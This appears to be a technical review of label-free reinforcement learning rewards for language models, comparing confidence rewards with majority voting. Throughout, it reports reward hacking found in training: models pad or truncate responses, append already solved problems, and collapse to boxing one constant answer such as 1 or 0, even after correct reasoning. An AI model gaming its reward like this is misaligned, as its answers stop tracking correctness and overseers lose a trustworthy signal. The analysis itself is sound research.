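*H*(*q*, π) is the cross-entropy between an anchor distribution *q* and the model's distribution π. It is small when the model gives high probability to outcomes that are likely under *q*. The set *I* determines whether the two distributions are compared at every token or once, over final answers. The sign σ is −1 if the reward draws the model towards the anchor and +1 if it drives the model away. The function ψ is increasing.

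| Reward | Compared over | Anchor | σ | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Tokens | Uniform distribution | +1 | Subtracts a constant |
| Negative token entropy | Tokens | The model's own distribution | −1 | No change |
| Mean log-probability | Tokens | The token written | −1 | No change |
| Sequence probability | Tokens | The token written | −1 | Exponential of the sum |
| EMPO | Answers | The rollout's answer | −1 | Exponential |
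| Majority | Answers | The rollout's answer | −1 | Exponential |

With EMPO, for example, the anchor puts all its probability on the rollout's answer *a*, so the cross-entropy is −log *p*(*a*). Negating this and taking the exponential gives *p*(*a*), the answer's vote share in a very large group. The majority reward is derived the same way, except that He and colleagues first sharpen the answer distribution until the most common answer has a probability of 1. That answer then earns 1 and every other answer earns 0.

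They use the formula to argue that every reward with σ = −1 leads to the same "rich-get-richer" process. If likelier responses always earn more, each update widens the gap in probability between them and the rest. They present this as a proof sketch and exclude self-certainty, because the model's next-token distributions can be far from uniform in both likely and unlikely responses.

That objection applies to other rewards too. Under mean log-probability, the padded solution earns more than the short one although it is less likely. Negative token entropy doesn't depend on which token the model draws, so if a model could only answer "subtract", with probability 0.8, or "add", with probability 0.2, both answers would earn the same. Sequence probability always gives more likely responses a higher reward, and EMPO does the same for more likely answers, but this holds for the other rewards only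 under further assumptions. The formula works well for classifying the rewards, but it doesn't show that all six change a model in the same way.

### Why confidence rewards lower entropy

Zhang and colleagues analyze three confidence rewards separately, with one proposition for each. All three propositions concern policy entropy, which is token entropy averaged over the training questions.

1. **Negative token entropy.** The average reward is exactly the negative of the policy entropy, so maximising one minimises the other.
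2. **Self-certainty.** In a tabular softmax policy with *n* options, gradient ascent on the reward changes the logit of option *a* by η(*p*(*a*) − 1/*n*). Likely options therefore gain more than unlikely ones, and by the covariance law the entropy falls.
3. **Mean log-probability.** Under a natural policy gradient, each response's logit rises with its reward. The reward correlates with the response's log-probability, so the covariance is positive and the entropy falls again.

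The conclusions are plausible, but the proof for self-certainty describes a different algorithm from the one Intuitor uses. The proof differentiates the reward itself, while GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number and only makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. This difference hardly matters for the majority reward, but it does for self-certainty and negative token entropy. In a tabular model with a single choice, each of these two rewards is the same whichever option the model draws, so every advantage would be zero and GRPO would change nothing. They produce nonzero advantages only because long responses pass through different distributions, so some rollouts score higher than others. GRPO then moves probability towards paths on which the model was already confident. This will usually lower entropy, but proving that it must would take a separate argument.

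Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of algorithm matters. When they optimised self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, but training with GRPO stayed stable.

The argument for mean log-probability holds exactly if all responses have the same length. If lengths differ, the reward can favour a padded response over a shorter, more likely one, so the covariance could in principle be negative. Experiments still support the general conclusion. Zhang and colleagues measured a steady fall in policy entropy with all three rewards, and the three curves were nearly identical.

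### Where answers and tokens part ways

If all eight rollouts give the answer 69, a majority reward makes every advantage zero. A confidence reward still gives them different scores because their texts differ, and GRPO magnifies the differences when it divides by the standard deviation. If four rollouts score −0.300 and four score −0.301, their advantages are +1 and −1, just as they would be for scores of −0.3 and −0.6. Training therefore keeps pushing the model towards a single text after the answers agree.

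A confidence reward can also favour an answer that only one rollout gives. The rollout that works out 7 × 12 as 74 might continue with high confidence to 59 and earn the highest score in the group, while the majority reward would give it 0. But if most of the group makes the same mistake, a confidence reward, unlike a majority reward, can still favour a correct rollout.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested how well confidence in different parts of a response predicts accuracy. Confidence in the last stretch of the response predicted accuracy much better than confidence in the opening, but confidence in the tokens of the final answer alone predicted it poorly. This is probably because the earlier text has already determined the answer. For example, a model that has written "84 + 15 =" will be almost certain of 99, even if it should have subtracted. A vote can reveal this kind of mistake because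 it compares rollouts that took different earlier steps.

The most practical difference is that a confidence reward works on any text, because it doesn't require extracting and comparing final answers. Zhao and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems for 50 updates without running any of its programs. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a test of writing code, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 57.2%. Voting on programs would have required a way to tell when two different programs do the same thing. EMPO extends voting to free-form answers by clustering them, but the clustering depends on judging which answers mean the same thing.

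### The early results

Zhao and colleagues also compared the two families directly by training Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with seven rollouts per problem, and changing only the reward. The table gives accuracies in per cent. CRUXEval-O tests reasoning about code.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
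| Ground truth | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, the majority reward matched the ground-truth reward almost exactly, and self-certainty did slightly worse. Self-certainty did better on code, which the training problems didn't include. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to self-certainty rewarding the whole text and not only its end result. Their models wrote longer reasoning when trained with self-certainty, while the majority reward hardly changed the length.

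The LiveCodeBench score depends on the strength of the KL penalty. It was 15.3% with a coefficient of 0.005, 9.0% with 0.0001, and 8.1% without a penalty. The last two are slightly below the untrained model's score. The CRUXEval-O score improved at every setting tested. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family, the two rewards raised MATH accuracy by similar amounts, from 43.6% to 47.2% with the majority reward and to 47.6% with self-certainty.

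Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For every benchmark except GSM8K, they trained the model on the test questions, without the answers. Across five benchmarks, accuracy averaged 57.7% with RENT, 55.9% with a majority reward and 55.5% with self-certainty. The untrained model averaged 50.2%, and a model trained with random rewards averaged 52.8%.

RENT's lead comes from AIME 2024, where it scored 27.0% and the majority reward scored 17.2%, a gap of about three of the test's 30 questions. On the other four benchmarks, RENT averaged 65.4% and the majority reward 65.6%. The listed settings include only five rollouts per question. If the majority vote also used five, it was much noisier than TTRL's vote, which used 64.

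Confidence rewards produced gains quickly. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLSC for only 10 or 20 steps, using 16 samples per question, and accuracy rose by 21.2 points on MATH-500 and 13.4 points on AIME 2024. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports meaningful gains after as few as ten steps of minimising entropy, but warns that reducing the loss beyond a certain point may harm reasoning. After ten steps, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.8% on MATH-500 when trained with Intuitor and 59.6% when trained with correct answers.

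Agarwal and colleagues give two conditions for such gains, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. The starting model must already assign useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand.

### How much of the gain is formatting?

A model is unlikely to learn much mathematics in 20 updates. Zhang and colleagues argue that it mostly learns to format its answers correctly. A grading program usually looks for the final answer inside a marked box and scores a response as wrong if it can't find one. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH-500 by whether the answer and the format were each correct. The accuracies in this analysis match those of their self-certainty run.

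| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 | 261 |

In the first 20 updates, the number of responses in the wrong format fell from 67 to 3. The number of responses a grader would accept rose from 260 to 288, although the total number of right answers fell by two. After another 20 updates, the gain had almost disappeared.

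The last total in this table differs from the published one. Zhang and colleagues report 235 right answers after 40 updates, but their rows add up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so they appear to have swapped the totals. The loss is therefore 30 right answers, not the 56 implied by the published total. The rows also cover only 495 or 496 of the 500 questions, but the gap is too small to matter. The total could stay steady while the model improved on some questions and got worse on others, but on this evidence the early gain comes almost entirely from format.

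Some of the improvement comes from finishing before the length limit. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a polynomial division whose remainder is −13*x* + 3. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the remainder after about 2,800 tokens, then kept revisiting how to write it until it reached the limit. After 40 updates with the token-entropy reward, it solved the problem briefly and correctly. After 80, it took a shortcut, added up the terms incorrectly and answered −5*x* + 3.

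They explain the change through 14 "transitional words", such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps", which tend to appear where the model is uncertain what to write next. In runs that rewarded self-certainty, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates in Qwen3-1.7B's responses, and from 0.007 to 0.003 over 40 updates in Qwen2.5-3B's. They argue that losing some of these words reduces needless hesitation, but losing more stops the model from reconsidering a wrong step.

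The word counts fit the early change better than the later decline. Between updates 40 and 80, the frequency of these words in Qwen2.5-3B's responses hardly changed, but the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 52.6% to 45.4%. Something besides the loss of these words must have contributed to the decline.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the formatting explanation by training models with a reward for correct format alone. RENT did better than this reward in 25 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the format reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.2% to 77.4%, and RENT raised it to 82.3%. Formatting therefore can't explain all the gains in these experiments. These models had already learned to follow instructions, so they had less to gain from better formatting.

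The two groups disagree about such models. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 63.6% to 49.6% on MATH-500 after 80 updates with a self-certainty reward. They link the decline to the model's lower starting entropy, and an experiment on blended models supports this. The training questions may explain part of the disagreement, since Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly trained and tested on the same questions. Neither group measured formatting under a majority reward, but that reward should also teach formatting, because a rollout without a readable answer can't match the pseudo-label.

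### How long runs fail

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five of these rewards, leaving out EMPO. Training made one pass through DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They tuned the settings separately for each reward and tested the models on three sets of competition problems.

- **Slow decline.** With the majority reward and with self-certainty, performance declined gradually, and neither run collapsed within the single pass.
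- **Very short answers.** With sequence probability, responses shrank until they were too brief to be useful, while token entropy fell.
- **Repetition.** With negative token entropy and mean log-probability, the model filled its responses with repeated text.

Rewarding sequence probability favors short solutions, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. If the reward is instead the average confidence per token, the model can raise it by padding the solution with text that is easier to predict than the rest, such as repetition. The majority reward doesn't depend on length.

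Zhao and colleagues saw the same biases in smaller experiments. When they rewarded the total log-probability, responses quickly became short and accuracy dropped. When they rewarded the mean, responses became too long and training destabilised. In a longer comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy peaked at a similar level with negative token entropy and self-certainty as rewards, but then declined steadily with the entropy reward and held steady with self-certainty.

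It is less clear why self-certainty should be stable, since it is also an average over tokens. He et al. suggest that pushing a distribution away from uniform is less aggressive than raising the probability of the chosen text. In their tuning runs, self-certainty also improved the model less than any other reward did, so it may be stable partly because it changes the model less.

Rewarding self-certainty can also lead models to pad their answers. Zhao and colleagues scored responses with a frozen copy of the starting model instead of the current one. After about 100 updates, the model learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. With their original settings, a seven-billion-parameter model went on to unrelated problems after solving the one it was given, and training made this worse. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate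 and more rollouts fixed it.

Nor is self-certainty always the safer choice. The results of Zhang and colleagues on MATH-500 reverse the ranking from one model to another:

| Model | Untrained | Self-certainty, 80 updates | Mean log-probability, 80 updates | Negative token entropy, 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 45.4% | Collapsed by update 20 | Collapsed by update 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 52.2% | 57.9% | 78.8% |

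The limit of 3,072 tokens per response probably contributed to the 78.8%, because it penalises a model that checks its work at length. On AIME 2025, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, the same training reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.0% to 30.8%. That test has few questions, but the drop suggests that shorter reasoning helped on MATH-500 mainly because it fitted within the 3,072-token limit.

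The most extreme failure in these experiments came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a weak starting model that often wrote repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts even before training. Zhao and colleagues rewarded it for low token entropy, and within a few updates it repeated the same character whatever the prompt. A majority reward gives no reward for such text, because it contains no answer to count. But it would give the full reward to a model that wrote the same readable answer to every question.

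## Why can training end in the same answer to every question?

A majority reward scores each question separately, so a model that gives each question its own consistent answer gets the same reward as one that gives every question the same answer. Several research groups have seen training end in this second outcome, called constant-answer collapse, on mathematics and science problems.

### The collapse of an SRT run

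Shafayat and colleagues observed this collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SRT on the 17,398 math problems of the DAPO set. At 16 problems per step, one pass through the set takes about 1,087 steps. They measured accuracy on three sets of held-out contest problems, with 32 responses per problem. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in a comparison run rewarded using the correct answers. It peaked around steps 400 to 600, at roughly twice the model's starting accuracy and about three quarters of the comparison run's final accuracy. Then it fell, while the comparison run kept improving slowly.

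As accuracy fell, the reward the model earned from its own votes jumped, so the training algorithm was succeeding at its actual objective, which was agreement. The KL divergence per token from the starting model also jumped, even though the reward included a small penalty on that divergence.

By step 1,200, early in the second pass, the model answered every prompt with a few incoherent tokens followed by `\boxed{1}`, the notation that marks a final answer. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. Before training, the model began sensibly by limiting the square roots to multiples of 5 up to 44, which leads to the correct answer of 8. After training, it wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Its response to another problem was a row of slashes and a boxed 1.

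"Entropy collapse" here refers only to the answer entropy, which vanished. The token entropy rose because the text before the answer became almost random. The reward depends only on what is in the box, so it does not keep the rest of the text meaningful. Suppose a response consists of one token drawn uniformly from 10,000 possibilities and five certain tokens that spell out the boxed 1. Its token entropy averages 1.54 nats, about three times that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

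### Why a constant answer earns full reward

Rollouts earn the maximum reward when they all agree, whatever their answer. Shafayat and colleagues point out that always answering 1 is therefore an optimal policy under this objective. Giving each question its own fixed answer is also optimal.

Mutual information separates these cases. Let *X* be a question drawn at random from the training set and *A* the model's answer to it. Then

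$$I(A;X) = H(A) - H(A\mid X)$$

*H*(*A* | *X*) is the answer entropy used so far, averaged over questions. *H*(*A*) is the entropy of the pooled answers to all questions. The difference, *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *X*), measures how much one can infer from an answer about which question the model received. A majority reward pushes *H*(*A* | *X*) down and is highest when it reaches zero, but the reward does nothing to keep *H*(*A*) from falling too.

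The table shows this for a training set of two questions, the pencil problem (correct answer 69) and the perfect squares problem (correct answer 8). At the start of training, the model answers each question correctly 60% of the time and answers 1 otherwise. Entropies are in nats.

| Model | Pencils | Squares | Average majority reward | $H(A\mid X)$ | $H(A)$ | $I(A;X)$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
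| Start | 69 or 1 | 8 or 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 60% |
| Right answers | 69 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Swapped answers | 8 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Constant answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last three models earn the same reward. Only the model that always gives the same answer has zero mutual information, but the model with swapped answers shows that high mutual information doesn't imply accuracy. A ground-truth reward indirectly discourages a collapse in *H*(*A*), because different questions have different correct answers and a constant answer gets no reward on most of them.

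Training can end in the last row of the table, with the same answer to every question, only if training on one question changes the answers to others. If the model had separate parameters for each question, repeated votes would take it to the second row, because the right answer has the most votes at the start on both questions.

### Correct reasoning followed by a constant answer

A model can converge on a single answer even when the text before it stays coherent. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority reward on the 7,500 MATH training problems. Towards the end of training, nearly all the answers in its rollouts were 1. The average reward, which includes a point for a readable answer, rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. A model that always answered 1 would get about the same final accuracy,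 because 1 is the correct answer to about 2.4% of the problems.

Ye and colleagues also counted the different final answers in each batch, a rough indication of *H*(*A*). The count fell rapidly until the model gave the same answer across whole batches. Unlike in the SRT run, the overall KL divergence stayed low. It rose sharply for the tokens inside the answer box but much more slowly for the reasoning, so the model was still writing reasoning much like the starting model's and then replacing the conclusion.

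Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, a paper that proposes a more stable training method, print a full example. The problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of

$$3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3}}}$$

in lowest terms. The model with a majority reward simplified the fraction correctly to 109/33 and added 109 and 33 to get 142. In the next sentence it gave the value as 0 and boxed that.

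Models trained with confidence rewards failed on the same problem in other ways. The model rewarded for low token entropy also reached 109/33, but then kept adding layers to the fraction until it ran out of space. The model rewarded for self-certainty never started on the fraction and wrote heading after heading about understanding mathematics. On a programming question, both models repeated themselves again, while the majority-trained model reasoned coherently and answered correctly. This is a single example, but it suggests that giving a constant answer to math problems may not carry over to every kind of task.

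The collapse also occurs outside mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with a majority reward on physics, chemistry and biology problems. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model was asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration with 100 g of water. It correctly calculated that 68.4 g of sucrose was needed, but boxed 0 as its final answer. Another problem asked for the maximum speed of a wheel under a constant torque τ₀ and a friction torque equal to *k* times its speed. The model derived τ₀/*k* and again boxed 0. All rollouts agreed on 0, so both responses earned the full reward.

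These examples were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often the collapsed models still solved the problems. They do show that a model can work out a correct solution and, in the same response, give the same final answer it gives to every other problem. The vote counts only the boxed answer, and on these problems that answer no longer depended on the reasoning.

Other papers describe the same loophole but don't report a training run in which a model exploited it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model that exploits majority voting by answering 0 to every math problem. Chen, Fu and colleagues note that repeating a frequent symbol in the answer box can maximise agreement without making the answers correct. None of this work establishes why the constant answer was 1 in two runs and 0 in the others. A plausible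 guess is that small whole numbers are common answers to many kinds of problem, so the model already gives them some probability on almost every problem when training starts.

### How one answer can spread across questions

Ye and colleagues offer a formal argument. They model the score of answer *k* to a question *x* as

$$\ell_k(x) = w_k^{\top}h(x) + b_k$$

where *h*(*x*) is the network's internal representation at the point where it writes the answer. The bias *b*ₖ is the same for every question. A group of *G* rollouts with answers *a*ᵢ changes it in proportion to

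$$\Delta b_k \propto \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\,a_i=k}\hat{A}_i$$

The sum is positive for the answer that wins the vote, so the update makes that answer more likely for every question, including questions where it is wrong. The answer is then more likely to win votes on those questions too, and each win raises the bias again.

A common guess that leads narrowly on many questions can get a much larger shared push than a good answer that leads clearly on one. In a made-up batch of 16 questions, ten are hard, and the model's answers to them are so scattered that the answer 1 leads with only 20% of the rollouts. On each of the six easier questions, a different answer leads with 60%, and 1 gets 10%. Without division by the standard deviation, each hard question adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the bias for 1, and each easier one subtracts 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the total is 1.24. The leading answer to an easier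 question gains 0.24 from its own question and almost nothing from the others.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in majority rewards share a component across a batch, whereas earlier explanations treat each prompt separately. Wrong votes for 99 on one question and 12 on another push the shared parameters in different directions, but wrong votes for 1 on many questions push them in the same direction, so their effects add up.

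Ye and colleagues build a "theorem" on this formal argument, but the argument only shows how training could lead to a constant answer, not that it must. It holds all other scores fixed while *b*ₖ rises, but the same update also changes the question-specific part of each score, which can lower the score of the answer 1 on questions where it loses the vote. The output layers of the Qwen and Llama models have no bias term, although any component shared by the representations *h*(*x*) would act like one. The proof also shows that a fully collapsed model stays collapsed because unanimous groups have zero advantages, but this is equally true of a model with a separate fixed answer for each question.

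Their experiments are better evidence. If the collapse runs through the answer tokens, then blocking the updates to those tokens should prevent it. Ye and colleagues did this by ignoring the tokens inside the box when computing the gradient, while still using them to compute the reward. Training then stayed stable for ten passes through the data, and collapse returned when they removed the block. They also tried partial blocks:

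| Share of the usual reward gradient on answer tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Stable |
| 25% | Stable |
| 50% | Gradual decline |
| 75% | Rapid collapse |

These results make it hard to attribute the collapse to the reasoning text alone. A model could still learn to give a constant answer in another way, by writing "so the answer is 1" just before the box, although that didn't happen in these runs.

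Ye and colleagues also explain why the reasoning can remain intact. A KL penalty adds up over all the tokens in a response, so changing a few tokens in the boxed answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing hundreds of tokens of reasoning. This fits their low KL measurements and the examples in which a correct derivation ends in a boxed 0, but not the SRT run, where the reasoning disappeared too. The two groups used different models, algorithms and forms of the penalty, and no experiment has isolated which of these differences matters.

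Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that there are two further causes. The first is that a large training set keeps supplying new problems, which pushes the model towards a simple rule that produces agreement on all of them. When they trained on only 30 test questions, the model settled on one answer per question and its accuracy held up. The DAPO run is also consistent with this explanation, because accuracy peaked before the end of the first pass, when the model had not yet seen any problem twice. Memorising an answer to one problem could not have raised its reward later in that pass, but learning a rule that applied to unseen problems could have.

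Collapse can happen without new problems, however. Rahman and colleagues used only 1,024 science problems, 64 per step, so their model had seen each one about 30 times when it collapsed.

The second conjecture is that difficult problems speed up collapse, because it is easier for the model to abandon what it learned in pretraining than to solve them. The made-up batch suggests a more specific version. On a hard question, few rollouts may give the correct answer and the wrong answers may differ from one another, so a generic guess needs only a small share of the rollouts to become the most common answer.

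### One-class solutions in clustering

Classifiers have the same problem when they are trained without labels. Grandvalet and Bengio's objective then rewards only confident predictions, so a classifier can get the best possible score by putting every example in the same class with full confidence.

Information-maximisation clustering blocks this solution with a second entropy term. For *N* examples, it maximises

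$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p(\cdot\mid x_n)\right)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H\big(p(\cdot\mid x_n)\big)$$

The first part, the marginal entropy, is the entropy of the average prediction, and it rewards using many classes. The second part rewards confident predictions. Together they are the mutual information between the example and its class. With ten classes, a classifier that always chooses the same class scores 0. A classifier that gives one class all the probability for each example, and chooses all ten equally often, scores log 10, or 2.30 nats.

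The counterpart in a consensus reward would be a bonus for *H*(*A*). SRT, EMPO and the method of Ye and colleagues have no such term. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* acknowledges that objectives like EMPO's may allow trivial solutions, but its entropy filter works on one question at a time, so it can't identify an answer that is the same for every question.

The bonus is also hard to carry over from clustering to mathematics. A classifier has a fixed list of classes and often a rough idea of how common each should be. Math answers have no such list, and the bonus would be highest if every question had a different answer, although in real problem sets many answers repeat. A small batch also gives a poor estimate of *H*(*A*). With 16 questions and one fixed answer each, the estimate can't exceed log 16, or 2.77 nats. A model could also earn the bonus without doing any mathematics,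 for instance by always returning the first number in the question.

*How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) uses mutual information for a different purpose, to encourage varied responses to the same question. It rewards the mutual information between a response and a latent prefix, an extra input that steers how the model responds, so that different prefixes tend to produce different responses. This reward wouldn't stop the model from giving the same answer to every question, because the responses could differ in wording and still all end in the answer 1.

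### Uninformative agreement in peer prediction

Peer prediction, a family of methods for paying people for reports that nobody can check, such as reviews, deals with the same problem among people. These methods compare each person's report with those of others. The simplest rule pays two people when their reports agree. Everyone always sending the same report is then an uninformative equilibrium, because nobody gains by sending a different one.

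Suppose two graders independently judge whether essays are good or bad. Half the essays are good, and each grader is right 80% of the time. If both report honestly, they agree on 68% of the essays (0.8² + 0.2²). If both always report "good", they agree on all of them, so graders paid for agreement earn more this way than by reporting honestly.

One remedy subtracts the agreement between reports on *different* essays, which reflects only the graders' general habits. Another takes the determinant of the table of joint reports, which is zero if either grader's reports carry no information.

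| Reports | Same-essay agreement | Minus different-essay agreement | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Both swap "good" and "bad" | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both remedies remove the advantage of giving the same report every time, but neither can detect labels that have been swapped consistently. The same problem arose with the swapped answers to the two math questions.

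Researchers have applied this kind of remedy to language models. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) scores models with the determinant. It proves that truthful reports maximise the score against a truthful peer, and that only relabelled versions of the truth score equally well. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models, and its scoring penalises both deceptive and uninformative answers. Its main theorem is that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof requires all participants to share the same prior beliefs, an assumption the paper calls unrealistic.

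Neither result carries over directly to majority voting on math problems. The determinant requires the same short list of possible reports for every question, as in true-or-false judgements. Rollouts also differ from human graders, who have to settle on the same report, perhaps without being able to communicate, if they want to exploit a payment for agreement. Rollouts all come from one set of parameters, so a single update can move them all to the same answer. In self-training, informative answers therefore have to earn more than a constant answer, as well as being an equilibrium.

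## When does collapse set in, and what gives warning of it?

Accuracy usually rises before it falls, so the value of a majority reward depends on how long the rise lasts and whether anyone can tell when it is ending. He and colleagues give the most detailed account of the timing. In their standard run, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, so one pass through the data took about 270 steps.

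Early in the run, the model matched or beat one trained with correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, test accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those an answer key would give, also fell. He et al. varied four training settings for each of five rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. They then combined the most stable settings in one long run, which collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the training data.

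They suggest that the pattern may be a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. Their experiments support this for the settings they tuned, but those settings didn't include the reward itself or the source of the labels.

A step count from one paper can't be used as a training limit in another. Shafayat and colleagues' SRT run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, while He and colleagues' longest run went through more than 60,000 before it collapsed.

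### Why the early steps go well

Lucky hits explain part of the early success, because many individual rewards are right even when the pseudo-label is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers another reason. Each prompt's rewards push the model's parameters in some direction, called the gradient, and an update adds up the gradients of all the prompts in a batch. If wrong labels push in unrelated directions on different prompts, their effects largely cancel, while the effects of right labels have a common part that accumulates.

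Suppose that the vote is wrong on a share ε of the *B* prompts in a batch. The paper calculates the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update that an answer key would give:

$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here *s*ₑ and *s*₉ are the typical sizes of one prompt's error and ground-truth gradient, and ρₑ and ρ₉ measure how closely the errors and the gradients, respectively, align across prompts. For example, a batch might have 256 prompts, half the votes wrong, errors as large as the gradients, and ρ₉ = 0.02. If the errors are unaligned (ρₑ = 0), the misdirected part of the update is 29% as large as the ground-truth update. If ρₑ = 0.04, it is 71% as large, and a bigger batch would hardly reduce it.

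In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the ground-truth gradients had an alignment of 0.022 on prompts with a correct majority. The errors of the majority reward had an alignment of only 0.0004, about what a random reward would produce. The paper also compared updates from two separate halves of the prompts. Their cosine similarity was 0.606 when both updates used the ground-truth reward and 0.600 when one used the majority reward instead, where 1 would mean the same direction. Changing the reward therefore added little to the difference in direction caused by using different prompts.

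A wrong label has little effect even on the question it was assigned to. In the first training batch, the vote was wrong on 76 of the analysed questions, yet the combined update still favoured correct answers on 82% of those 76. In another test, flipping up to 30% of the correct rewards at random left the update's direction intact. That direction was destroyed when the same share was flipped by a single rule across all prompts, which targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses.

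The good phase could therefore end when the same wrong answer wins on many questions, because those errors don't cancel. But the errors measured in the paper at steps 10 and 20 were still unaligned, so those measurements don't test this explanation of the later fall. The paper describes the match between the two rewards as local, and its ground-truth run ended with higher held-out majority accuracy.

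### Settings that move the date

He and colleagues changed one setting at a time in their standard run, with these results for the majority reward:

| Setting | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per problem | 32 | Collapse within 180 steps |
| | 16 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| | 8 or fewer | Stable for the whole pass |
| Mini-batch size | 1 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| | 16 or 32 | More stable as the size grows |
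| | 64 | Most stable |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 or 0.8 | Unstable early |
| | 1.0 | Best balance |
| | 1.2 | Stable for longer, but with a lower peak |

More rollouts make a vote more reliable, but He et al. argue that they also strengthen the majority's signal and so speed up convergence. Larger groups may also speed it up because they are unanimous less often and so keep penalising rare answers for longer. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time, 66% of groups are unanimous with eight rollouts, 44% with 16 and 19% with 32.

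The mini-batch size sets how many problems go into each parameter update. With a size of 64, each step has one update, which uses fresh rollouts. With a size of 1, each step has 64 updates, most of which use rewards from an older version of the model. He et al. blame these outdated rewards for the fast collapse. But 20 steps with a size of 1 also contain 1,280 updates, more than the longest stable run made, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of outdated rewards from that of the number of updates.

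Raising the temperature to 1.2 delayed collapse with most confidence rewards (negative token entropy, mean log-probability and sequence probability). With self-certainty, it kept entropy high and made the results worse. A small KL penalty delayed collapse only briefly with the majority reward.

The starting model matters at least as much as these settings. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model with prior supervised fine-tuning, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. In the Llama family, supervised fine-tuning only delayed collapse.

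The larger model failed sooner in both size comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and OctoThinker-3B, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8B version. He et al. suspect that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, especially since newer models also did better than older ones. Qwen3-14B-Base, trained by Shafayat et al., behaved mostly like their 7B model, with stable accuracy on MATH and a collapse on DAPO.

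### Training on few problems

Collapse is more likely when the training set contains more problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k, from 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the majority reward rose while correctness fell. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the runs on 32 never collapsed and those on 512 always did.

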